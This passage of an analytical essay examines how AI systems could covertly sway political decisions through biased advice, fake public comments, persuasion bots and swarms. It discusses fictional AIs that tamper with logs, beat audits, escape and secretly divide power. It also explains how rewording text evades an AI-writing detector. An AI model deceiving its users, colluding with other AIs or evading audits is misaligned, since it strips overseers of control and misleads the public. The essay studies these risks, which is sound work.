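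In his defence, Amodei distinguishes letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task, such as designing a drug. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, says he often favours the latter. The distinction works for cars and drugs but is harder to apply to advice. Summarising a report for a minister is a self-contained task, but the adviser with the lenient test also only completed a task, and got twice as many projects approved as an honest test would have. Wang's and Altman's position has the same weakness, because a minister can keep the final decision and still know only what the AI has chosen to tell her.

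### Whether a cleverer adviser is a worse one

Economists have long studied what happens when one person, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who knows more and wants something different. In the 2019 blog post *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson used this research to challenge the fear that more capable AIs will serve people worse. He was answering the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had warned, among other things, that advisers might manipulate investors into thinking they had made a difference.

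Hanson's argument is about "agency rents", the extra that agents can take because nobody sees everything they know and do. Economists' models usually assume that agents reason perfectly, and so are as clever as an agent can be, yet the rents in these models are typically modest. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing someone to manage the kingdom, where it is far from obvious that the child would do better with someone stupider. Hanson says anyone who thinks AI is different has to explain why.

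For *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson searched the research and asked specialists, but found only two papers in which the principal reasoned less well than the agent. The usual model assumes that both reason perfectly, so it cannot show what happens as the gap in reasoning ability grows. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, which excludes harmful actions the principal did not foresee. Small changes in a model's assumptions can also reverse its conclusions. Carlier and Davidson therefore concluded that the research offers little evidence for or against the worst fears about AI. They did think that economists could usefully model how much AI agents might take for themselves, and that competition would limit this, since it is easier to copy an AI than to train another human expert.

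Hanson replied in the comments that real principals are often unaware of what their agents could do, and that researchers would have built such models if the existing ones had failed to explain much. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, had objected in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* that economists assume courts and other institutions can punish a dishonest agent, which nobody can count on with a powerful AI. Commenters on Armstrong's post suggested testing Hanson's example by checking whether advisers have deposed child rulers more often than adult ones.

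Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of the minister supports part of each side's case. She reasons perfectly and still gains nothing from her adviser, but she loses nothing either, because she can always ignore the test. The AI can make her worse off than she would be with no adviser only by deceiving her about the rule. A cleverer adviser can presumably do that more easily, but Carlier and Davidson found that almost nobody had modelled this gap in understanding.

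Hanson lists traits that make agents hard to manage, and these may be a better guide to the danger than intelligence is. They include hiding information, being hard to replace and being able to coordinate easily. One AI model advising every ministry could have all three, even if it were no cleverer than a good civil servant.

### When a second adviser helps

Suppose the minister also hears from an opponent of new power stations, who can test the same projects. After the lenient test, she is exactly 50% sure that each project that passed is sound, so the opponent needs to raise only a little doubt to make her reject it. The first adviser can prevent this by using a stricter test that fewer unsound projects pass. As long as any doubt remains about a project, one adviser can gain by testing it further, so they stop only when the minister knows which projects are sound, even though neither of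 them wanted to tell her.

Collina and colleagues prove a more general result for AI advisers. Their example is a doctor consulting several AIs, each of which wants the patient to recover but also favours one manufacturer's drugs. The biases cancel out, so the average of the AIs' aims matches the doctor's. The proof assumes only that some weighted mixture of the AIs' aims is close to the user's. Under further conditions, competition serves the user about as well as one perfectly loyal AI would. In one version, the user tries all the AIs and keeps the best, so each has a reason to be useful.

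A second adviser who shares the first one's aim adds nothing. If three AIs all secretly favour gas, any mixture of their aims also favours gas, and the minister hears the same advice three times. The scenario about the politician raises two further doubts. AIs with different aims might still collude, and one AI may never find out what another has told the politician, so it couldn't correct the advice.

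Shared mistakes are a separate problem from shared aims. If the errors of *N* forecasters have an average correlation of *r*, the average of their forecasts is only as accurate as that of *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of ten copies of the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, which made the copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they did no better than one copy.

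Changing supplier may not help much. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 forecasting questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, which would make the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent models. That probably exaggerates the problem, because Spiro measured each error as the gap between a forecast and what happened. By that measure, two people who answered 50% to everything would have a correlation of 1 without sharing any misconception. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the general point that models can seem to agree too much because some questions are hard for everyone. The models Spiro tested were also old. Spiro found no clear sign that their errors had spread to skilled human forecasters, though the study was too small to rule it out.

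People who take advice from the same model can also come to disagree less. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), advice from one model moved people's decisions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, a small but clear effect, even though the model flattered whatever each person was inclined to do. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier theory on why organisations may still end up using the same model. Each can gain by choosing the most accurate system available, but together they lose the benefit of making different mistakes.

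Rival advisers protect a minister best when they have different goals and can examine the evidence for themselves. Three AIs from three companies would offer her little protection if an official gave each the same one-page summary of a 400-page report.

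## Manufacturing the appearance of public opinion

A minister also learns second-hand what voters want. A government planning a power station may commission a poll or hold a consultation, in which anyone can comment on the plan. Members of parliament get letters and see arguments online. Someone who wants the station built could fake the poll, the comments, the letters or the online arguments.

The number of fakes needed depends on the channel. In a poll of 1,000 people in a country with 50 million adults, each answer stands for 50,000 people, so a few dozen fake ones can matter. In an open consultation, fakes have to outnumber the genuine responses, but one person can send any number of them unless officials check names. Letters have to convince whoever opens them. In an experiment published in 2023, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to some 7,200 American state legislators,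 some written by people and some by GPT-3, a 2020 model. The reply rate was less than 2 percentage points lower for the AI's emails.

### Millions of comments on each side

People were faking public opinion on a large scale before today's AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging them for faster delivery. Nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments it received were fake, according to a 2021 report by New York's attorney general (Arbel 2021, Associated Press).

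The broadband industry had spent $4.2 million on a campaign for repeal. It hired marketing firms to recruit supporters with gift cards and prize draws, but nearly all of the firms made up the responses, 8.5 million in total (Common Dreams, 2021). The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew, and three of the firms agreed to pay $4.4 million (Next TV, *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*). Most of the other fake comments supported net neutrality, and about 7.7 million of those apparently came from one college student in California (The Daily Beast, *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*).

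The FCC repealed the rules that December. Its majority had proposed the repeal before the comments arrived, so the fake ones probably did not cause it. But the attorney general concluded that many of them gave the FCC "cover".

People suspected fraud at the time, partly because of the names on the comments. beSpacific's *Fake Comments* reproduces the report's example of a comment submitted in the name of Kenneth Langsam, who had died seven years earlier. Finding out who was responsible took until 2021. Investigators needed internal emails, invoices and bank records, according to the report's summary in Benton Institute's *New York Office of the Attorney General*.

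Farrell and Schneier argued in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* that the fraud came to light because it was crude, and that AI would be able to write genuine-seeming comments in bulk. AI can now do this, but a comment filed under a dead person's name is just as suspicious when its wording is original, and so is an invoice for fake comments. The industry's campaign cost about 50 cents per fake comment. AI can cut the cost of writing them to almost nothing, but it cannot supply millions of real people who will confirm that they wrote the comments.

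### Vapes and gas heaters

The more recent cases are less clearly the work of AI than their headlines suggest. In October 2026 Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore published a study of a 2023 British government consultation on smoking and youth vaping. The health department had classified 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as coming from bots. News reports called these AI bots, but Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) notes that the responses contained no writing. All but two answered the same three multiple-choice questions, and over 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, a pattern that a simple script could have produced.

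The department left these responses out of its analysis (Bowthorpe, 2026, *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*), and the ban on disposable vapes went ahead. Of the remaining valid responses, 79.6% supported the plans, according to a newspaper report quoted in *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026). If officials had counted every response, support would have fallen below 20%. Maani and Gilmore could not check the department's classification or find out who had sent the responses.

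Fake comments may have affected a California air quality decision in June 2025. The board of greater Los Angeles's air quality regulator voted seven to five to reject new fees meant to shift buyers from gas heaters to electric ones. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the plan, while most items attract fewer than ten comments. The *Los Angeles Times* used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns (Government Technology, *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*).

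The volume of emails made the regulator's staff suspicious, and some of the emails were odd. One thanked the regulator's executive officer for opposing a rule that his agency had written. *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* (Takemura) reports that staff contacted 172 of the supposed writers. Only five answered, and three of them knew nothing about the emails. Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were false. CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in this campaign, and nobody has shown that he did. Twenty-two state and local officials asked prosecutors in March 2026 to investigate, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) by the Sierra Club, an environmental group that had supported the rules.

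Insiders told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. The consultant who ran the campaign said that the platform "made the ultimate difference", though in a sponsored article. But almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. If two members had voted differently, the result would have been reversed, so either the emails or the threat of a lawsuit could have been decisive.

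Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. Ten people named on emails to the San Francisco Bay Area's air regulator denied sending them. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to constituents who had supposedly written in favour of a gas pipeline, but the constituents did not know what the commissioners were talking about. In both places, as in Los Angeles, the evidence came from asking the supposed senders, which works however well the email is written.

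Checking that the authors are real and consented does not expose AI-written objections when people willingly send them. Planning Magazine describes a British service that uses AI to help residents object to housing projects. These residents mean what they send, even if they did not write it. Officials can still overestimate public anger, because objections that take a minute each indicate less anger than the same number that take an evening each.

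### A poll answered by a machine

Pollsters recruit many of their respondents online and pay them small fees. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that takes surveys as an invented person with a consistent background and opinions. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), he reports the agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, the trick questions pollsters use to catch bots and careless people. Each completed survey cost about five cents, while a human participant might earn $1.50.

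Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 false responses would have changed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls before the 2024 American presidential election. The numbers are small because the candidates were almost level. In a poll of 1,500 people, a one-point lead is 15 people, so 16 false answers can reverse it. Raising support for a power station from 50% to 60% in a poll of the same size would take 375 false answers, a fifth of the enlarged sample.

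Westwood showed that an AI can pass the checks, but did not show that anyone has corrupted a published poll this way. Pollsters who choose addresses at random and mail out invitations at least know that someone lives at each address. Those respondents might still use a chatbot to answer the survey, but their answers would not be coordinated toward a common aim unless the chatbot had one.

### Thirty-four accounts on Reddit

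The best-documented test of AI in a real online debate took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used 34 accounts to post AI-written replies without telling the forum's users or volunteer moderators. A researcher read each reply before it was posted.

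*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses an archive that Reddit later allowed the moderators to release. The archive contains 1,532 comments from 33 of the accounts, in 1,515 discussions. The Zurich team gave a total of 1,783 comments, according to a news report reposted by Administrata.

Many of the accounts used invented life stories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that one claimed to have survived statutory rape and another wrote as a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the comments claimed an identity in the first person, 65% appealed to personal experience, and only 4% claimed formal qualifications. They used a language model to do the counting and checked samples of its work.

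The experiment came to light because the researchers told the moderators about it in March 2025, after it had ended, as part of the plan their university had approved. The moderators informed the forum on 26 April, in a post reproduced as CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*. They complained that the team had switched from values-based arguments to personalised ones without going back to the university's ethics commission. The commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, because it thought the findings important and the risks minimal (Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes its reply). After Reddit said it was considering legal action, the university told 404 Media that the results would not be published.

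### What readers and spam filters noticed

The team's draft summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. But some users may have had doubts and kept quiet, because the forum's rules discourage such accusations. The moderators had to suspend those rules before people could discuss the fake accounts.

Reddit's automatic spam filters did better than its users, and the researchers reported that the filters had blocked 21 of the 34 accounts. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, point out that the order of events is unclear and that nobody has explained why the other 13 accounts stayed up. Blocking an account as spam does not reveal who runs it or what it is for, and the moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them.

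The operation was also small, at about 15 comments a day. A campaign big enough to dominate the forum would have given the filters and users much more to detect.

### How persuasive the accounts were

The team analysed replies to 478 posts. An AI that saw only the post earned a delta 17% of the time, compared with about 3% for human replies. An AI that also had guesses about the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics earned one 18% of the time, so the personal details made no clear difference. This agrees with Hackenburg and colleagues' findings on tailored arguments. A model trained on comments that had won deltas earned one 9% of the time.

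These figures probably overstate how persuasive the AI was. The team had replied to 1,061 posts but excluded more than half of them because they were later deleted. Across all 1,783 comments, the accounts earned 137 deltas, a rate of just under 8%. That is still well above the human rate, though the two rates may be based on different ways of counting comments. The AI could also invent experiences to suit its argument, which most human users presumably did not do. Alpert and Adams add that some of the users it persuaded may have been bots.

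Some of the advantage is probably real. It remained after the team controlled for reply speed, and the most successful version outscored about 98% of the forum's expert persuaders. But a delta is a public acknowledgment from someone who asked for counterarguments, and nobody checked whether the change of mind lasted a week.

The experiment also could not show whether AI accounts can steer a community, because the 34 accounts never tried to make one opinion look popular. Each reply argued against whatever the original poster believed, so persuading a supporter of nuclear power might cancel out persuading an opponent.

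### Many voices with one aim

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) warns about AI-controlled accounts that try to manufacture the appearance of public opinion. Its 22 authors include Nick Bostrom and the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa. The paper defines a swarm as a set of AI-controlled personas that keep their identities and memories over time and work towards a shared goal with little human supervision. Each persona writes differently, and all adjust to how people respond.

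The main danger they describe is a false consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, so one operator running a thousand apparently unconnected accounts could mislead them, just as the four sources that all traced back to one AI misled the politician.

Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and the experimental support so far comes mostly from simulations. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) put 80 AI agents with a fixed opinion among 200 simulated people and had them discuss a topic for 50 rounds. The share holding the agents' opinion rose by 33 percentage points on capitalism, but by only half a point on feminism. On abortion, 20 agents had no visible effect, and 80 had little lasting effect if they left after ten rounds.

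The simulated people were language models too, and they seem very easily led. In one test, a single agent whose posts reached all 50 members of a group raised its side's share from 10% to 43%. Real people arguing about abortion online probably don't change their minds this easily. The swarm also made up more than a quarter of the participants in the main test, a far larger share than a campaign could expect in a national debate.

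Speed could help a swarm learn which messages work. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to test millions of small variations in their messages and spread the most effective ones at machine speed. But each test has to wait for people to read and react. Suppose 2.0% of readers respond to one version and 2.2% to another. A campaign would need about 80,000 views of each version to detect the difference reliably, so a million such tests would take 160 billion views. Larger differences would take fewer views to detect.

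### The Russian accounts of 2016

The best evidence against alarm comes from the 2016 American election, when a Russian company called the Internet Research Agency ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. For a study published in 2023, Gregory Eady and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users during the campaign and worked out which of the Russian posts could have appeared in their feeds. 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, which was heaviest among strong Republicans. In the last month of the campaign, the average user could have seen about four of these posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure to the posts and changes in people's attitudes or votes.

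The study covers one platform and cannot exclude a small effect. Schroeder and colleagues point out that the Russians wanted to spread distrust as well as change opinions. They think the campaign suffered because human staff are expensive, slow to publish and slow to learn from results. AI largely removes these problems. An AI persona can hold a long conversation with every stranger who replies, and the Reddit experiment suggests that some would be impressed.

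But the Russian posts mostly reached people who already leaned toward the views they promoted, and they were a small part of what anyone read. Better-written posts might attract more readers, but they would still compete with the news media and politicians, who can also use AI. A swarm would be much more effective if its operator also controlled how posts were ranked, as Agent-5 does in Kastner's story.

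Eady's result is less reassuring about officials than about voters. The California emails only had to persuade a few board members that residents thought gas heaters were better, not persuade the residents themselves. Faking public opinion to a small committee may therefore work even where changing it would fail, especially if the members have no other evidence of what residents think. A properly sampled poll of residents would have been a useful check.

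Officials could also protect themselves by ignoring the number of comments and considering only the arguments. That suits a technical question, such as whether a reactor is safe. But when the question is how much people mind higher bills, the number of people who write is part of the evidence, and ignoring it would discount genuine comments along with fake ones. Schroeder and colleagues warn that some manipulators may even welcome exposure, because people who have seen one faked campaign find it easier to dismiss a real one.

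## Whether small effects add up to control of a decision

Two changed votes would have reversed the California board's decision on gas heaters. Most political decisions involve more people or wider margins, and a covert AI can probably influence each person only slightly. Whether such small effects can change the outcome depends first on how close the decision already is.

### A chamber of 101 members

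Suppose the power station bill needs 51 votes in a chamber of 101 members, and each member independently has a 48% chance of voting yes. The bill gets between 48 and 49 votes on average, but chance typically moves the total by about five votes either way, so the bill passes about 34% of the time. If an AI raises every member's chance to 50%, the bill gains only two votes on average, but its chance of passing rises by 16 percentage points, to 50%.

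If the members had started at 40%, the same shift would have raised the bill's chance of passing only from about 2% to 5%. The bill would have been more than ten votes short on average, and two extra votes would seldom have closed that gap.

A small shift matters more in a larger body. If members vote independently, raising each one's chance of voting yes from 48% to 50% raises the chance of passage from 45% to 50% in a committee of nine, and from 10% to 50% in an assembly of 1,001. In an electorate of a million, the same formula gives a side with 48% support practically no chance of winning. No forecaster would believe that a month before polling day, because voters don't decide independently. A scandal or a jump in fuel prices can move many of them at once.

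The last column of the table includes such events, on the assumption that they move every member's chance up or down together, typically by ten points.

| Each member's chance of voting yes | Chance of passage if members decide independently | Chance of passage if shared events also move them |
|---|---|---|
| Raised from 48% to 50% | From 34% to 50% | From 43% to 50% |
| Raised from 40% to 42% | From 2% to 5% | From 18% to 24% |

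When shared events also influence members' votes, the AI's push has less effect on the close vote and slightly more on the lopsided one. The AI does not control the result in either case. To make passage about 95% likely, it would have to raise each member's chance of voting yes from 48% to 58% if members decide independently, and to about 68% if shared events also influence them.

An AI that knew which members were undecided could influence only those members and still have a large effect. Suppose 49 members are certain to vote yes, 49 are certain to vote no, and the other three each have a 50% chance of voting yes. The bill passes if at least two of the three vote yes, which also has a 50% chance. Raising each of those three members to 60% raises the chance of passage to about 65%, nearly as large a gain as the AI got by moving all 101 members two percentage points.

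### One adviser for the whole chamber

Now suppose that every member starts with a 48% chance of voting for the bill and asks an AI about it, and that the advice raises that chance to 58% or lowers it to 38%. If the members all use different AIs, each as likely to advise for the bill as against it, the advice cancels out and the bill still has a 34% chance of passing. If they all use the same AI, the advice moves them all in the same direction. The bill then passes about 95% of the time if the AI advises for it and less than 1% of the time if the AI advises against it.

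The members are no easier to influence than before, but the result now depends almost entirely on one answer from the AI. Shared events can also shift votes across a whole chamber in a direction nobody chose, but someone who controlled the AI could choose the direction.

Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the AI Futures Project, described an extreme version on the 80,000 Hours podcast. If one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, he said, "basically 10 minds" would get to decide almost everything.

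That describes a future in which AIs make most decisions. Members of a parliament today also listen to their party leaders, who often shift them all the same way by much more than ten points, though everybody knows who the leaders are and roughly what they want. One model doesn't give everyone the same advice, either. A member who asks for the best arguments against the power station will probably get them. If the model mainly helps members say what they already think, sharing it may not make their votes much more correlated. The danger is greatest when many members have no firm view and ask an open question, such as whether the bill is any good.

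### A factor of ten

In Kastner's story, Agent-5 makes a chief executive ruler of the United States, which is a much larger task than steering one bill. When the AI Futures Project posted the story on the forum LessWrong, readers argued about whether Agent-5's methods could achieve so much.

A sceptical commenter thought the story depended on very slight sabotage of the chief executive's opponents and on media bias just too small for people to notice, and doubted that these could raise his odds of success more than tenfold. A tenfold increase could still be a large effect. In the chamber of 101 independent members, raising each member's chance of voting yes from 48% to about 55%, or from 40% to about 45%, would multiply the odds of passage by ten. But a chief executive with a one in a thousand chance of taking over would have only about a 1% chance after a tenfold increase.

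The commenter compared Agent-5 with TikTok, which could have tilted its video feeds a few years ago but, in the commenter's view, could never have put a much more pro-Beijing candidate in power. Any massive shift in the balance of power would probably be obvious to the people losing it. The AI might then try to discredit them, but the commenter said this would be a fairly blatant operation followed by a giant cover-up, rather than influence so subtle that nobody could find it even with all the logs.

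One reply was that Agent-5 is a collective of millions of copies, and it compared them to humanoid robots fighting an army. A single robot would have to be a vastly superhuman fighter to win, but a million expert ones probably could. Kastner agreed. He credited a commenter named Daniel with the point that Agent-5 could nudge things all over the internet, and added that it could tailor each nudge to the person receiving it. He tentatively thought that the AI would have a good chance with the political skill of the best humans, provided it also knew what every human actor wanted and could coordinate its influence on all of them.

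These replies have some force in the chamber example. Coordination makes all the pushes go the same way, and an AI that knows what people want can tell which three members to work on. But acting through millions of copies also raises the risk of exposure. If each nudge had a one in a million chance of leaving evidence that somebody noticed, the chance that at least one of a million nudges would do so is 63%. And because the copies are all the same model, evidence against one would cast suspicion on the rest.

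Both sides qualified their positions. After another reader pointed out that *AI 2027* rates Agent-5 as "wildly superhuman" at politics, the sceptic corrected the original comment, limited the objection to weaker AIs, and accepted that an AI with such skills would be more likely than not to succeed at the manipulation in the story. The sceptic had said from the start that the factor of ten was a low-confidence guess. Kastner said he should perhaps have stressed that the chief executive starts with power and prestige, and that he could have risen at least part of the way through luck and political talent.

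Kastner also suggested that the chief executive could take credit for the benefits Agent-5 brought. The sceptic replied that this was a very different scenario. If the chief executive already had a 10% chance without a secretly loyal AI, that alone would be alarming. A tenfold increase in his odds would then be decisive, because it would raise his chance from 10% to about 53%.

Researchers have studied nudging large categories of people extensively, but a different commenter knew of no evidence that an AI could get particular individuals to do particular things, and nobody supplied any. Most of the persuasion experiments measured averages over thousands of volunteers, so they are weak evidence of whether three undecided legislators would change their minds. Small groups can be closely divided, though. Another reader thought that the OpenAI board crisis of 2023 could have turned out differently,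 and that an AI working inside a company could affect its choices by biasing the experiments behind them.

### Rivals and deals

In Kastner's story, the chief executive's company is three to six months ahead of its rivals, but their AIs still limit what Agent-5 can do undetected. The chief executive and Agent-5 therefore lobby the government to combine all American computing power in one project, supposedly to stay ahead of China. The heads of the other companies suspect him and win permission for their own AIs to audit Agent-5, which recognises the tests and hacks the equipment. When the results come back clean, officials attribute the remaining suspicions to envy. The losers do notice that something is wrong, as the sceptic predicted, but they can't convince anyone with the power to act.

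A scenario from early 2026, set in the same fictional world, gives the leading company only a one-month advantage. The most advanced AI in this scenario, Agent-4, pursues its own aims and serves nobody. The president orders it and a rival company's AI, Elara-3, to examine each other. Agent-4 has already tampered with its own logs, and it points out whatever looks suspicious in Elara-3's records. The human scientists find the results ambiguous but think Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, and the president shuts it down.

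But Agent-4 has escaped by then, after letting Chinese hackers steal a copy. It offers its services to dozens of governments, and more than a dozen start to use it. In the end, Agent-4, Elara-3 and a Chinese AI agree to divide outer space among themselves. Elara-3 tells the White House about the deal, but the other two tell their governments only about the arms control treaty that will help enforce it.

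The audit results in both stories are invented, so the contrast between them is not evidence about real audits. It does suggest that rival AIs can be relied on as a safeguard only if they are capable enough to understand what they are inspecting and would not gain more from a deal with the suspected AI than from exposing it.

Competition can also protect a decision without exposing any covert influence. If one AI raises each member's chance of voting yes by six points and a rival lowers it by five, the net change is one point, even though the members may have heard a great deal of persuasion. The power station bill's chance of passing then rises from 34% to 42%. A covert AI also can't answer a rival openly without showing which side it is on.

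*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes a friend's argument that there is mostly an efficient market for power. People resist and adapt when they meet a new trick, so a method that works once may not work again. The paper replies that humans such as Lenin and Bonaparte managed to take over countries, so an AI could back several ambitious people and put more resources behind those who made progress. Lenin failed for years before war gave him an opportunity, and an AI could also wait for the right conditions.

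The arithmetic of the portfolio argument holds if the attempts are independent. Twenty candidates with a 5% chance each would give the AI a 64% chance of at least one success. But candidates in the same country would compete with one another, and a single crackdown could stop several of them. The historical examples also don't show that a bid for power can be concealed. Lenin's opponents knew that he wanted power. These cases show only that opposition can fail after it forms.

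Persuasive AI might spread power more widely if everyone had it. One commenter expected more people to enter politics and make the distribution of power more even, but also raised the possibility that the few who controlled the most expensive machines would use them to gain power over everyone else.

### What fades and what stays

Even without opposition, the influence an AI can build up is limited because its effects fade. Suppose it shifts someone's view by one point each month and 40% of the accumulated effect lasts to the next month, roughly the share that remained after a month in one of the large British experiments. The total levels off at about 1.7 points, however many years the conversations continue.

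In practice, the fading seems to slow over time, since about 15% of the effect remained after five to ten months in the later experiments. If 15% of each push never faded, twelve monthly pushes would add up to about three points, and the total would keep growing slowly. Both calculations assume that the twelfth conversation works as well as the first, which nobody has shown. People could tire of the argument or start to take it for granted.

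Laws and appointments last longer than opinions. If the power station bill passes while support is briefly two points higher, the station will still be there after support falls back. In Kastner's story, each loyal adviser the chief executive installs makes it easier to install the next. An AI could therefore get lasting results from temporary effects if it had some control over timing.

A plan that needs several successes in a row is much harder. Five separate votes with a 34% chance each will all succeed about 0.5% of the time. If the AI raises each chance to 50%, all five will succeed about 3% of the time. That is more than six times as likely, but the plan will still almost certainly fail. If each success improved the odds of the next, as in the story, the plan would be more likely to work, but the AI would have to get through the early votes before that helped.

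### Drift with nobody steering

All of this assumes that someone, human or AI, wants a particular result. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over politics without anyone intending it.

Governments serve people partly because of elections, but also because they depend on people to pay taxes, run offices and staff the police and army, and those people can refuse to cooperate. States that live mainly on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and have less need to listen to them. If AI came to produce most taxable income and do most of a government's work, every state could end up in that position. States would have reason to go along with this, because one that kept slower human officials might fall behind its rivals. Companies that profited from AI could also spend some of the money lobbying for rules that favoured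 wider use of AI.

Elections and parliaments might carry on as before while politicians increasingly asked AIs what laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant. Suppose every AI adviser honestly recommended the energy policy that raised the most tax, and data centres paid most of that tax. After twenty years of such decisions, the electricity grid might suit data centres far better than households, although nobody had planned it. This would not be steering, because there would be no hidden aim.

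Such a drift would be hard to detect by looking for a culprit. Each AI could be doing exactly what its users asked, so auditors testing the models for secret loyalties would find none, and there would be no fake accounts to trace. Drift also makes deliberate steering harder to recognise. If energy policy keeps moving in a direction that suits one company, somebody may have tampered with a model, or ordinary incentives may be at work. If a covert AI pushed policy the same way as those incentives, people could easily attribute its effects to them.

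Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the loss of human influence directly. Possible indicators include AI's role in forming policy, how far democratic procedures still affect outcomes, and the complexity of legislation, which is a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. They acknowledge that many of these systems have no outside reference point to measure against. They also say it is an open question how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. For instance, a rise in AI-written parliamentary motions could be a sign of either.

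*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* criticises this argument and guesses that dangers of this kind are about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also disputes that handing decisions to AI has to be bad, because humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and an AI that really served them might increase their effective control. Gradual problems may also leave more time to respond than a coup, which might become apparent only when it was too late to stop.

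In an interview with David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, Rob Wiblin raised the related objection that if people own all the AIs, they would seem to keep the income the AIs produce, and so their economic power. Duvenaud thinks competition can produce a race to the bottom even if each person's AI is perfectly loyal.

Much of the disagreement is about whom the AIs would serve. A defender of the paper argued online that companies, states and other organisations develop and deploy most AI, and that these organisations serve people much less well than they appear to. AIs loyal to them could leave people without influence even if the AIs worked exactly as intended. A critic replied that people could ask their AIs what would happen under different forms of government, and avoid any that the AIs predicted would leave humans powerless. This works only if the AIs making the predictions have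 no hidden aims, which someone would have to establish first.

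## Tracing who wrote a text and where its wording came from

An investigator who suspects that an AI has influenced the power station bill can start with the bill and related documents, such as the minister's statement and the members' speeches. Their style may show that a machine wrote them, and passages they share with other documents may show who supplied the wording.

### A detector that shows its reasons

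For *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Minerva Suvanto and three colleagues built an AI detector that anybody can inspect. Most detectors give a verdict without a reason a person could check.

To get human and AI writing on the same subjects, the researchers took 1,400 British and 1,400 Swedish parliamentary texts from 2014 to 2020, before the public had chatbots, and had Google's Gemini summarise each one. In a new session, a model wrote a full text from each summary, much as it would for a politician who typed in a few key points. Gemini wrote all of the Swedish versions and half of the British ones, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote the rest.

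The program divides these texts into paragraphs and drops any shorter than 30 words. Its features are single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and each starts with a weight between −1 and 1. For example, a word that occurs 30 times in the AI paragraphs and 10 times in the human ones starts at (30 − 10) / (30 + 10), or 0.5. The program then classifies the training paragraphs repeatedly. After each round, it lowers the weights of features that led it to flag human writing as AI and raises those of features in AI writing that it missed.

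To judge a new text, it calculates

s = α + Σ wᵢfᵢ

where fᵢ measures the presence of feature i in the text, wᵢ is that feature's weight, Σ means adding up over all the features, and α is a constant. If s is zero or more, the program labels the text as AI-written. Scores far from zero are more reliable. In the team's checks, nearly all paragraphs that scored above 6 or below −6 got the right label.

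One AI-written passage, about Britain working with its partners for peace and stability, scored 13.6. The AI texts tended to use "United Kingdom" where people had written "UK", and changing that alone cut the score to 8.8. Replacing several more words cut it to 2.9, still on the AI side. An online tool meant to make AI text seem human barely lowered the score. When the team asked Gemini to do the same job, it brought the score down to about −0.3, though its version was much shorter. The test covered only one passage, but it suggests that an AI can get past the detector more easily than an aide who swaps a few words.

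### What the detector found

The team ran the program on newer texts, up to April 2026, first scoring each text as a whole and then scoring its paragraphs separately. In the second run, the team counted a text if at least one paragraph was clearly on the AI side, with a score of at least 5 in English or 7 in Swedish.

| Texts | Flagged as a whole | At least one flagged paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| British, 2021 | 0.1% | 2.4% |
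| British, 2026 | 2.1% | 15.5% |
| Swedish, 2021–22 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| Swedish, 2025–26 | 6.5% | 9.4% |

None of the texts disclosed that AI had helped to write them. The team searched for words such as "ChatGPT", "Copilot" and "language model" and read every text that contained one. Guidelines for both parliaments recommend disclosure but are not binding.

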